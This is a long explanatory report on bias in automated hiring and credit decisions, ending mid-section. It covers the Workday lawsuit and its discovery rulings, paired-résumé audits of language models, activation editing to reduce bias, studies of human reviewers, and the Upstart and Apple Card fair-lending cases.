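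The March ruling also dismissed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act because the applicants had not connected the alleged discrimination to the state, but it let them file a new complaint. In it, they said that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools at its California headquarters, and that the screening and rejections are carried out from there. On 22 June 2026, Lin found this sufficient. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain the two main steps in the reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. First, California's Supreme Court had already held that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities, so Workday's liability need not depend on that of its customers. Second, applying California law to conduct inside California does not extend the law beyond the state, even if the applicant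 lives elsewhere.

Workday's objection is somewhat persuasive, since a person in Ohio applying for a job in Ohio would not expect California law to apply. But if the ruling stands, people across the country could bring claims under California law against a vendor that runs its screening from California. Those claims would matter more if federal disparate impact claims became harder to win.

The disability part of the June ruling did not decide whether Workday's software can detect illness. Jill Hughes, one of the added plaintiffs, has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin had dismissed her claim in March because nothing in the complaint explained how the tools could detect either condition. The amended complaint alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from medical leave or from work patterns typical of treatment and recovery. As HR Dive reported, Lin refused to throw the claim out,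 but the dispute was only about whether Hughes had permission to add these allegations. Workday did not challenge whether they were legally sufficient, as a lawyer notes in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

Workday won two smaller points. Lin dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck a theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the applicants did not have permission to add them.

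### Who has the data to measure a gap

Measuring a gap requires applicants' records, their ages and the labels they received. Workday hosts the records, but its contracts give ownership to each customer and normally bar Workday from looking at confidential personal data. In 2025 Lin expected that Workday could retrieve the data the case needed, because the contracts make an exception for court orders. Ages could often be estimated from graduation years.

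A ruling on 29 May 2026 made this harder. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because the contract says the customer owns the data and Workday therefore lacks legal control over it. The applicants' lawyers may have to request the data from each employer separately.

Beeler also refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* says attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. However, Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits, according to a Norton Rose Fulbright article summarised by PYMNTS. If that data includes ages and labels, the applicants' experts could run their own tests.

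The privilege ruling may encourage companies to test for bias, since they can learn about a problem without giving opponents evidence. But it also makes it easier for them to withhold the results from the employers that rely on the tool. Bussing similarly advises employers to audit hiring results by protected group and to involve a lawyer to protect the information.

An employer that audits only its own applicants may have too few to detect a gap between groups. Suppose a tool labels 20% of applicants under 40 as "strong" but only 15% of those over 40. At an employer with 100 applicants in each group, the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is 5.4 points. Across 100 such employers, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The vendor is best placed to pool the records, but it needs its customers' consent.

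### What the agent theory changes for vendors and employers

The parties control different parts of the process.

| | Employer | Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant records | Owns those of its own applicants | Hosts all customers' records, with restricted access |
| AI features | Switches them on or off | Can see which customers use them |
| Labels | Sees them and decides how much they count | Produces them, and can look them up with the customer's consent |
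| Model | Cannot inspect or retrain it | Can change it |
| Workday's bias tests | Sees only what Workday shares | Holds the results |

If courts adopt the agent theory, the company that can change the model will have a financial reason to do so, and one fix could help applicants to every employer that uses it. Employers would still be responsible for their hiring, even when they delegate it. An employer worried about Candidate Skills Match can already switch it off, though its recruiters would then have more to read, or have recruiters review applications before seeing the labels.

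Vendors could also respond by redesigning their products to resemble the spreadsheet in Lin's example, so that each employer has to choose the criteria itself. That would give employers more control but also return most of the legal risk to them, and it would not necessarily reduce bias.

The Duane Morris lawyers advise employers to review the warranties, indemnities and audit rights in their vendor contracts. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, so it can move the cost of a lawsuit from employer to vendor or the reverse. It cannot take away an applicant's right to sue either of them, and it does not change the tool. Audit rights are more useful for reducing bias, because they could entitle an employer to see test results and labels broken down by group. A clause allowing the vendor to pool customers' data for bias testing would help when a single customer's sample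 is small.

The court has not ordered Workday to change anything. The applicants want damages and an order stopping the alleged discrimination, but they would first have to keep their claims together in a group action and prove a disparity by age. Even then, Workday could argue that matching skills to a job is a reasonable factor other than age. Since *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), this defence has been easier to establish than business necessity under Title VII.

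### A different claim against Eightfold

AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* lists a related class action, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which is also ongoing. It was brought under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so the plaintiffs do not need to prove a gap between groups. The Act governs companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and others. People have the right to receive a copy of such a report before they are rejected because of it, and to dispute errors in it.

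The main legal question is whether a hiring vendor's assessment of an applicant counts as such a report. If it does, a vendor could break the law by ignoring these rights even if its scores were equally accurate for everyone. Winning could let rejected applicants see how the software had assessed them, which Mobley and the others still do not know, but it would not directly make a biased model fairer.

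## Language models that screen résumés

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a job advert and a résumé and recommend whether to interview the applicant. A company that screens résumés this way usually rents the model from a developer like OpenAI or Google and cannot retrain it. But anyone with access to the model can test it for bias by sending it résumés, so researchers know much more about bias in these models than in Workday's tools.

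Most recent models slightly favour Black and female names, whereas older studies found that human employers favoured white names. Instructing a model not to discriminate often fails under realistic conditions. Editing its internal calculations works much better, but few deployers have the access this requires. Human reviewers only partly correct biased recommendations, and in one experiment they mostly copied them.

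### The paired-résumé test

Economists developed the paired-résumé test to study human employers. They send out matched applications under names that suggest different races or sexes, so any consistent difference in replies must come from the name. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones in Boston and Chicago. A larger experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names.

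In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level US jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name distinctive of Black Americans and the other a name distinctive of White Americans. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs.

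A pair affects the result only when one candidate gets a yes and the other a no. Out of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, chose only the White-coded candidate in 953 and only the Black-coded one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. For gender, the researchers compared 48,048 pairs on 13 of the models.

| Model | Callback rate in the race test | Race favoured, in points | Gender favoured, in points | Pairs split in the race test |
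|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | No clear gap | Women, 0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | Black, 0.37 | No clear gap | 8.1% |
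| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | No clear gap | Women, 0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 | 9.2% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | Black, 0.40 | Not tested | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | No clear gap | No clear gap | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 | 5.9% |

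GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White-coded or male names. Every later model favoured Black-coded names or showed no clear racial gap. The smallest gaps, 0.37 and 0.40 points for race and 0.18 for gender, could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested.

Most of these gaps are small by the standards of employment law. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92% of White-coded candidates and 90% of Black-coded ones, a ratio of 98%, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, but it rejected Black-coded candidates about a quarter more often. Only Claude 3 Haiku fails the rule, accepting about 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 79%.

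GPT-5.4-mini had no clear racial gap, but its answer changed with the name in 7.4% of pairs (last column), a higher rate than GPT-3.5-turbo's. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. An applicant can therefore lose an interview because of a name even when the model favors neither group overall. Testing pairs of names from the same racial group would show how many of these changes are unrelated to race.

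### Why newer models favour different groups

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and social norms. Their evidence for a change between model generations is limited because it includes only one model from 2023.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after post-training, using candidate profiles that stated race, gender and disability outright. Before post-training, these attributes had small effects. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates.

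Across all the post-trained models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely than White ones. Disabled candidates were 6% less likely than non-disabled ones. Human employers showed a much larger gap in past experiments, giving disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses.

The difference between groups may come from the training data. Wang and colleagues examined safety training examples for Olmo-3, a model whose developers publish their data. Examples that argued for equal treatment of disabled people were 40% rarer than those about race and 34% rarer than those about gender. The finding is suggestive, but it covers one family of models and does not prove that the shortage caused the penalty. A model that passes a deployer's tests on race and gender can still disadvantage disabled applicants.

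Language models can still favour White applicants when used in other ways. University of Washington researchers reported in 2024 that three models ranking résumés favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. Those models ranked candidates against each other, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each one. Anyone deploying a model therefore needs results for the task their product performs.

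### What swapping names cannot measure

A name-swap test detects disparate treatment by showing whether a model responds to race or gender itself. However, it does not reveal bias in a model that ignores names but undervalues experience more common in one group.

Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, looked for that second problem in about 10,000 real applications. They removed names and other personal details, had nine language models score each applicant's fit for the job, and counted applicants as selected if they scored at or above the model's median. For each model, they divided the selection rate of the lowest-scoring racial group by that of the highest. The ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and all but one fell below the four-fifths threshold. GPT-4o, for example, selected 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of White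 applicants, 66% of Black applicants and 59% of Native American applicants.

These differences alone do not show that the models were unfair, because the groups may have applied for different jobs or had different qualifications. The researchers work for Eightfold, the hiring vendor in the *Kistler* lawsuit, and the study promotes Eightfold's own model, which scored 0.96. Still, the results show that hiding names does not guarantee equal selection rates. A deployer needs both tests, and the second requires real applicants' demographic data.

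### When a vendor's update reverses the bias

A fairness correction can go out of date when the model changes. Of three OpenAI models in the audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-coded names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-coded names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. If a deployer had corrected for the first gap by adjusting its decisions 2.12 points in favour of Black applicants, and its vendor then switched to GPT-4o-mini, the correction would add to the new model's bias and favour Black applicants by about 2.7 points.

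Title VII protects White and male applicants as well as Black and female ones, so White applicants might sue over a model that favours Black-coded names, even if that preference offsets discrimination elsewhere in the labour market.

A deployer can reduce this risk by asking its vendor to keep the model version fixed and to give notice before changing it. It can then run the paired test on the new version before accepting the update. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated a price of about $10.50 per 1,000 assessments for GPT-4o. At that price, the full race test would cost about $500, and a test of 1,000 pairs about $21. The smaller test would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it would probably detect a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's but would probably miss one as small as GPT-4o-mini's.

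General fairness scores are a poor substitute for testing a model on résumé screening, because a model's fairness can vary widely between fields. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) scored eight models from 0 to 1 for fairness in several fields. The smallest Llama model scored 0.75 on legal cases but 0.13 on recruitment, while Claude 4 scored 0.28 on legal cases and 0.71 on recruitment.

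### Anti-bias prompts fail in realistic conditions

The easiest correction for a deployer is to add an instruction telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fair hiring principles. One explicitly told the model neither to discriminate against historically disadvantaged groups nor to favour them.

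The instructions worked in simple tests, and the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

These additions produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points when the researchers added Meta's company description. With the same description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

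The gaps remained similar when the researchers deleted phrases from Meta's job description that welcomed people from all backgrounds and might have encouraged the models to favour minority candidates. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers added the strict selection rule. A deployer that tested its prompt only once could therefore introduce a large bias later by editing the job description.

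The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for references to race or gender, both by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. In one case, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her largely military IT experience would transfer to the job. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and gave that military background as one reason. Each explanation looks reasonable, so a recruiter who read only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

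Removing names would not completely solve the problem. When the researchers replaced names with a college affiliation, the models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried correcting the model by changing its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. A real layer produces thousands of numbers for each word or part of a word. The example below uses invented activations with only two numbers each.

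1. **Average the activations for each group.** The researchers ran short, artificial decision scenarios through the model, some about Black people and some about White people. Suppose the average activation is (8, 5) for the Black group and (2, 1) for the White group.
2. **Find the direction between the averages.** Subtracting one from the other gives (6, 4).
3. **Whiten the direction.** This means dividing each number by its standard deviation, so that a number that varies a lot anyway does not dominate. If the standard deviations are 2 and 1, the result is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1: (0.6, 0.8).
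4. **Find the neutral midpoint.** An activation's position along the direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The Black average is at 8.8 and the White average at 2.0, so the midpoint is 5.4.
5. **Shift each activation to the midpoint at run time.** If v is an activation, p its position and u the direction, the edited activation is v − (p − 5.4) × u.

Suppose a résumé with a Black-coded name produces the activation (8, 6). Its position along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = 9.6, which is 4.2 above the midpoint of 5.4. The edit subtracts 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (5.48, 2.64). The same résumé with a White-coded name produces (2, 2), whose position is 2.8, or 2.6 below the midpoint. The edit adds 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (3.56, 4.08).

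Both versions are now at 5.4 along this direction, so later layers can't use it to distinguish them. The distance between them has fallen from 7.2 to 2.4, and the remaining difference is at right angles to the direction. This difference remains because whitening tilted the direction away from the straight line between the two averages. The researchers accepted this because whitening did less damage to the Gemma-3 models' general ability.

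They make this edit for both race and gender, in every layer and for every piece of text. The edit uses the same formula for everyone and doesn't require a record of the applicant's race, so it is easier to defend against a charge of disparate treatment than separate thresholds for each group.

A simpler version moves every activation to zero along that direction instead of to the midpoint. In the example, this turns (8, 6) into (2.24, −1.68), far from either group's average. The Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers when the researchers tried this.

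### What the edit achieved and what it cost

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four open models. It typically reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It also reduced the gaps based on college affiliation, although the researchers had calculated the directions from scenarios unrelated to colleges. This is strong evidence that the edit works in new situations, where the anti-bias prompts failed.

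To measure side effects, the researchers tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and compared how often the models approved candidates.

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Acceptance rate before and after, realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
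| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The loss in exam performance was small except for Gemma-3 12B. The changes in the last column are more concerning. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the removal of bias, but this cannot explain Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group to the higher one's level would raise the average by only 6 points, so the edit must have made the model more lenient in general. Unless an employer using it also tightened its criteria, the employer would get about a quarter more candidates to interview.

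MMLU also does not measure how well a model chooses employees. The edit removes everything along the direction, which may include information relevant to the job. In the example, an applicant with the activation (5, 2) would also end up at (5.48, 2.64), where the edit put (8, 6). If the difference between those two applicants reflected their experience, later layers could no longer use that difference. An employer could check for this by comparing the edited model's choices with those of experienced recruiters, or with later job performance.

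*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) provides some evidence of this trade-off. In an experiment on Llama-2-7B, the researchers changed activations from one gender to the other, then trained a new classifier to detect the original gender. When the method only matched the groups' averages, the classifier was 94% accurate. A stronger method reduced this to 63%, but accuracy in identifying the person's profession also fell, from 56% to 50%. A refined version largely avoided that loss when the model was generating text.

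An edit can also remove too little. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found in a mortgage test that a model may give equal answers while still carrying racial information internally. The edit Karvonen and Marks tested covers only differences between Black and White candidates and between men and women, so it would not address the disability penalty.

The main obstacle for deployers is that hosted services do not give access to the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but could apply their correction only to open models. A deployer could switch to an open model, or ask its vendor to make the edit and share test results. The vendor would have to recalculate the directions whenever it changed the model. Vendors that offer this may be hard to find, since *Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes this family of techniques as newer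 and less widely adopted than other ways of reducing bias.

### Whether human reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Most deployers rely on human review instead. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Police also rely on human review for face searches without published error rates, but researchers have measured how well it works in hiring.

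Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each task, participants saw résumés from two White men, two men of one other racial group, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Names and memberships of student or cultural groups signalled race. Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so choosing three of them meant favouring one race. Across many tasks, an unbiased group would favour White candidates about half the time.

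Participants did the first task without AI and the next three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate level on the behaviour of real models. Participants completed 1,526 tasks across all jobs, and the table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendation | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
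|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no bias when they chose without recommendations. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants copied the bias almost exactly, and they resisted severe bias only slightly. Even those who said the recommendations were poor or unimportant changed their choices in some conditions.

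The experiment probably overstates how often people would follow the AI at work. Participants had little time and four equally good candidates, so they had no reason to disagree with the AI, and following it was an easy way to break a tie. Most were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no clear difference to the results. The experiment is most relevant to close decisions between similar applicants, where a small bias in the tool can determine who gets the interview.

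Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. The university reported that this reduced bias by 13%, but the study's results are less certain. The effect of task order depended on the status of the job, and no individual comparison was statistically significant. This evidence is too weak for an employer to rely on such a test to correct its software.

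European professionals followed AI recommendations much less closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people working in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant acted as either an employer or a lender, chose one person from each of 12 pairs of real people, and earned more if the chosen person performed well. Some had no AI, some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, and some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

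Participants chose the AI's preferred candidate only about 55% of the time, even when its grades differed clearly. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, which was discriminatory. This weak influence still changed which gender they favoured. Participants favoured women without AI, neither gender with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, partly because participants overrode it in favour of candidates they already preferred. The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

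The most encouraging evidence comes from recruiters doing their normal jobs. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of CVs. The recruiter could review or ignore this list, and could also search the database. The system hid candidates' names, photos and gender. The researchers compared the selection rates of women and men in the database as a ratio, with 1 meaning equal rates.

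| How candidates were selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human involvement | 0.70 |
| Recruiter chose from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiter ignored the list and searched | 0.81 |
| Recruiter reviewed the list, then searched for more people | 0.88 |
| All candidates contacted by recruiters who reviewed the list | 0.85 |

Reviewing the list closed about 30% of the AI's gap, and searching beyond the list closed more of it. But recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so some of the differences may come from the types of vacancy. The comparison also does not adjust for qualifications. Some imbalance remained after review. Even in childcare, where 64% of the CVs came from women, recruiters contacted men at a higher rate.

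Unlike Wilson's participants, the recruiters at Jobindex could look for people the software had missed, and they could not see a candidate's gender. A deployer could copy both conditions, and could record each recommendation alongside the final decision to see whether its reviewers narrow the gap. This would take staff time. Jobindex recruiters viewed an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, which is much of the work that employers buy screening software to avoid.

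## Credit models at Upstart and Apple Card

US lenders may not use race or sex to decide who gets credit, but a model that uses neither can still approve one group less often than another. Upstart, whose model assesses loan applicants for banks, let an outside monitor measure such gaps and search for a fairer model. The monitor found one that would have narrowed the gap between Black and white applicants with a small loss of accuracy, but it and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. At Apple Card, a public accusation of sexism led to changes within days, and a regulator later found no violation of the law.

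### How unequal approvals arise without race

Credit models rely on financial records, which differ between groups for reasons other than how reliably people repay. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) gives payday loans as an example. Payday lenders typically do not report repayments to credit bureaus, but unpaid payday loans often appear on credit reports. These loans can therefore lower a borrower's credit score but rarely raise it. People with little access to mainstream banks, who tend to belong to communities of colour, are more exposed to this problem.

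Other applicants have thin credit files, meaning they have too few accounts for a lender to judge them well. Someone who always pays on time but has only one credit card may get worse terms than someone with a mortgage, a student loan and several cards.

Lenders also cannot see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a report by the law firm that monitored Upstart, notes this limitation in the company's training data.

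US law distinguishes these effects from the use of a close proxy, which lenders generally understand to be a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected attribute. Using a close proxy counts as disparate treatment, just as using the attribute itself would. A credit score is correlated with race but also predicts default within each racial group, so a lender can usually defend using it unless a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

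### Estimating race from names and addresses

To measure a racial gap, a lender needs to know its applicants' race. Outside the mortgage market, US lenders usually do not have this information, so they estimate it. Upstart's monitor used a common method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where members of each group live.

Suppose that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. A Black person with that surname is therefore three times as likely as a white person with it to live there. The method combines the two facts:

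0.5 × 0.03 / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 75%

Relman Colfax counted an applicant with an estimated 75% chance of being Black and a 25% chance of being white as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one. Assigning each person to a single group would have meant discarding or misclassifying many uncertain cases. The firm estimated sex from first names and calculated age from dates of birth.

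These estimates are good enough to compare large groups but unreliable for individuals. A white applicant in a mostly Black neighbourhood counts partly as Black, which can hide part of a real gap. The monitor did not test for gaps affecting Native American or multiracial applicants because the method identifies them too poorly, so a model could disadvantage either group without the audit detecting it.

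### Upstart's use of education data

Upstart launched its lending platform in 2014, saying that unconventional data would help people with short credit histories. Its model considers where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged applicants from colleges serving mainly minority students more than otherwise similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, and the monitor later took no position on the report's findings.

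Five Democratic senators wrote to Upstart and other lenders about the issue. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, raised concerns about students at historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions.

Before any outside testing began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by graduates' incomes instead of students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for minority-serving institutions, which it defined as colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority racial group. For example, graduates of these colleges might earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges $50,000. The model would then treat a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 like a non-minority-serving college whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10% above their group's average.

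The adjustment removes the average difference between the two sets of colleges, but the 80% cut-off excludes many of the students the critics were worried about. Under federal law, a college can qualify as a Hispanic-serving institution with 25% Hispanic enrolment, but a college where half the students are Hispanic would get no adjustment from Upstart. Upstart said that the lower federal thresholds would have included too many colleges, including much of the University of California. The monitor did not test how the changes affected approvals.

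In December 2020 Upstart and the two groups appointed Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required the monitor to check for adverse impact and look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". It did not specify whether "maintain" meant no loss of accuracy or no significant loss. In a separate letter that year, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had also required Upstart to test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory models.

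### How a score becomes a refusal

Upstart is the vendor and can retrain the model. The banks that lend through its platform are deployers, and they control the rules around it. An application goes through four steps:

1. Each bank applies its own minimum requirements, such as a minimum credit score.
2. Upstart's model predicts how likely the applicant is to default or to repay early, which also reduces the lender's income.
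3. A pricing program converts the predictions into an annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of the loan.
4. Applicants receive an offer if their APR is below a bank's maximum. If it exceeds the maximum at every bank for which they are eligible, Upstart declines them.

A bank can therefore change its approval gap without changing the model. If the model sets an applicant's rate at 30%, a bank with a 25% maximum refuses the loan and a bank with a 35% maximum offers it. Raising the maximum may narrow the gap in approvals, which an audit of approvals alone would record as an improvement, but it can also widen the gap in prices, because the newly approved borrowers pay the highest rates.

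### The gaps the monitor found

Relman Colfax compared approval rates using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, but required a search for alternatives to the model when the ratio fell below 0.90 rather than 0.80. It chose the stricter threshold partly because developers can test changes to an automated model much more easily than changes to most hiring tests.

In early 2021, Black applicants had a lower approval rate than white applicants, and female applicants had a lower rate than male applicants, but only the ratio of Black to white approval rates was below 0.90. Hispanic applicants, Asian applicants and people aged 62 and over did better than their comparison groups. A year later, the ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90. Hispanic applicants now also had a lower approval rate than white applicants, but their ratio was above 0.90. The public reports do not give the exact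 ratios, so it is impossible to judge how serious the gap was.

Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher APRs. The monitor divided each difference in average APR by the standard deviation across all applicants, and none of the results exceeded its limit of 0.30. These tests covered only people who met at least one bank's requirements, so the gaps came from Upstart's process rather than the banks' entry rules.

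National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* reports that the company called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in racial inequities, including those in credit scores. That is plausible, and the monitor agreed that such gaps are common in credit models. But even a gap with causes outside the company can be larger than necessary for the model to work.

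The monitor also looked for close proxies by trying to predict borrowers' protected attributes from Upstart's variables. No single variable appeared likely to be a proxy for race, national origin or sex. Several predicted whether a borrower was 62 or older, which is common because many credit variables measure lengths of time. To test whether these variables did more than reveal age, the monitor trained the model on younger and older borrowers separately, with and without the variables. The variables still contributed to the model's predictions within an age group, so they were not solely proxies for age.

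As a precaution, Upstart agreed to limit the range of variables such as graduation year, so that the model treats everyone who graduated before a certain date the same. The tests could not rule out proxies that the model creates by combining several harmless variables.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

The monitor searched with an optimisation program that tried many combinations of Upstart's existing variables, leaving some out each time. For each combination, the monitor had to adjust the settings that control how the model learns, train a new version, and measure its accuracy and approval gaps. The monitor used estimates of race to help choose between versions, but no version used race to assess an applicant.

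An alternative had to meet several conditions:

- Its performance could not be meaningfully worse than the current model's.
- It had to pass the normal checks for a new credit model.
- It could not push another protected group's approval ratio below 0.90, or significantly worsen a ratio already below that line.
- It could not make predictions meaningfully less accurate for a protected group.

The 0.90 threshold makes it easier to find an acceptable model. In the monitor's hypothetical example, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 68% to 88% and lowers the ratio for women from 99% to 98%. A rule against any new disadvantage would block this large improvement because of the one-point drop for women.

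Two of the candidates received most of the monitor's attention.

| Model | Prediction error compared with current model | Approval ratio for Black applicants | Accepted loan offers | Lenders' expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | – | Below 0.90 | – | – |
| Model 2 | 4.8 points higher | Improved, exact figure withheld | +3.7% | −3.6% |
| Model 4 | 15.3 points higher | At least 0.90 | +10.5% | −12.2% |

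The error points are on Upstart's own scale. The public report does not give the current model's total error, so outsiders cannot tell what percentage increase 4.8 points represents.

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted defaults as well as the current model did. Model 4 would have approved more people who would repay, but also more who would default. Neither model went into use. Upstart had updated its current model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended using the same search on future versions.

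Both alternatives would have raised Upstart's direct income, because it earns a fee for each accepted loan, but they would have lowered the expected profit of the banks and investors that fund the loans. Upstart feared that these funders would take their money elsewhere.

The profit figures are probably too pessimistic. They are based on the assumption that the current model's predictions are exactly right, so any loan it predicts will be unprofitable counts as a loss. But in a check on older loans, the current model and both alternatives predicted more defaults than occurred, with Model 4 overpredicting the least. The calculation also leaves out the money that rejected applicants would have repaid.

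### The disagreement over accuracy

The monitor and Upstart used different tests to decide whether an alternative model was accurate enough. Suppose the current model's errors on five batches of loans are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's errors are 5 points higher on every batch.

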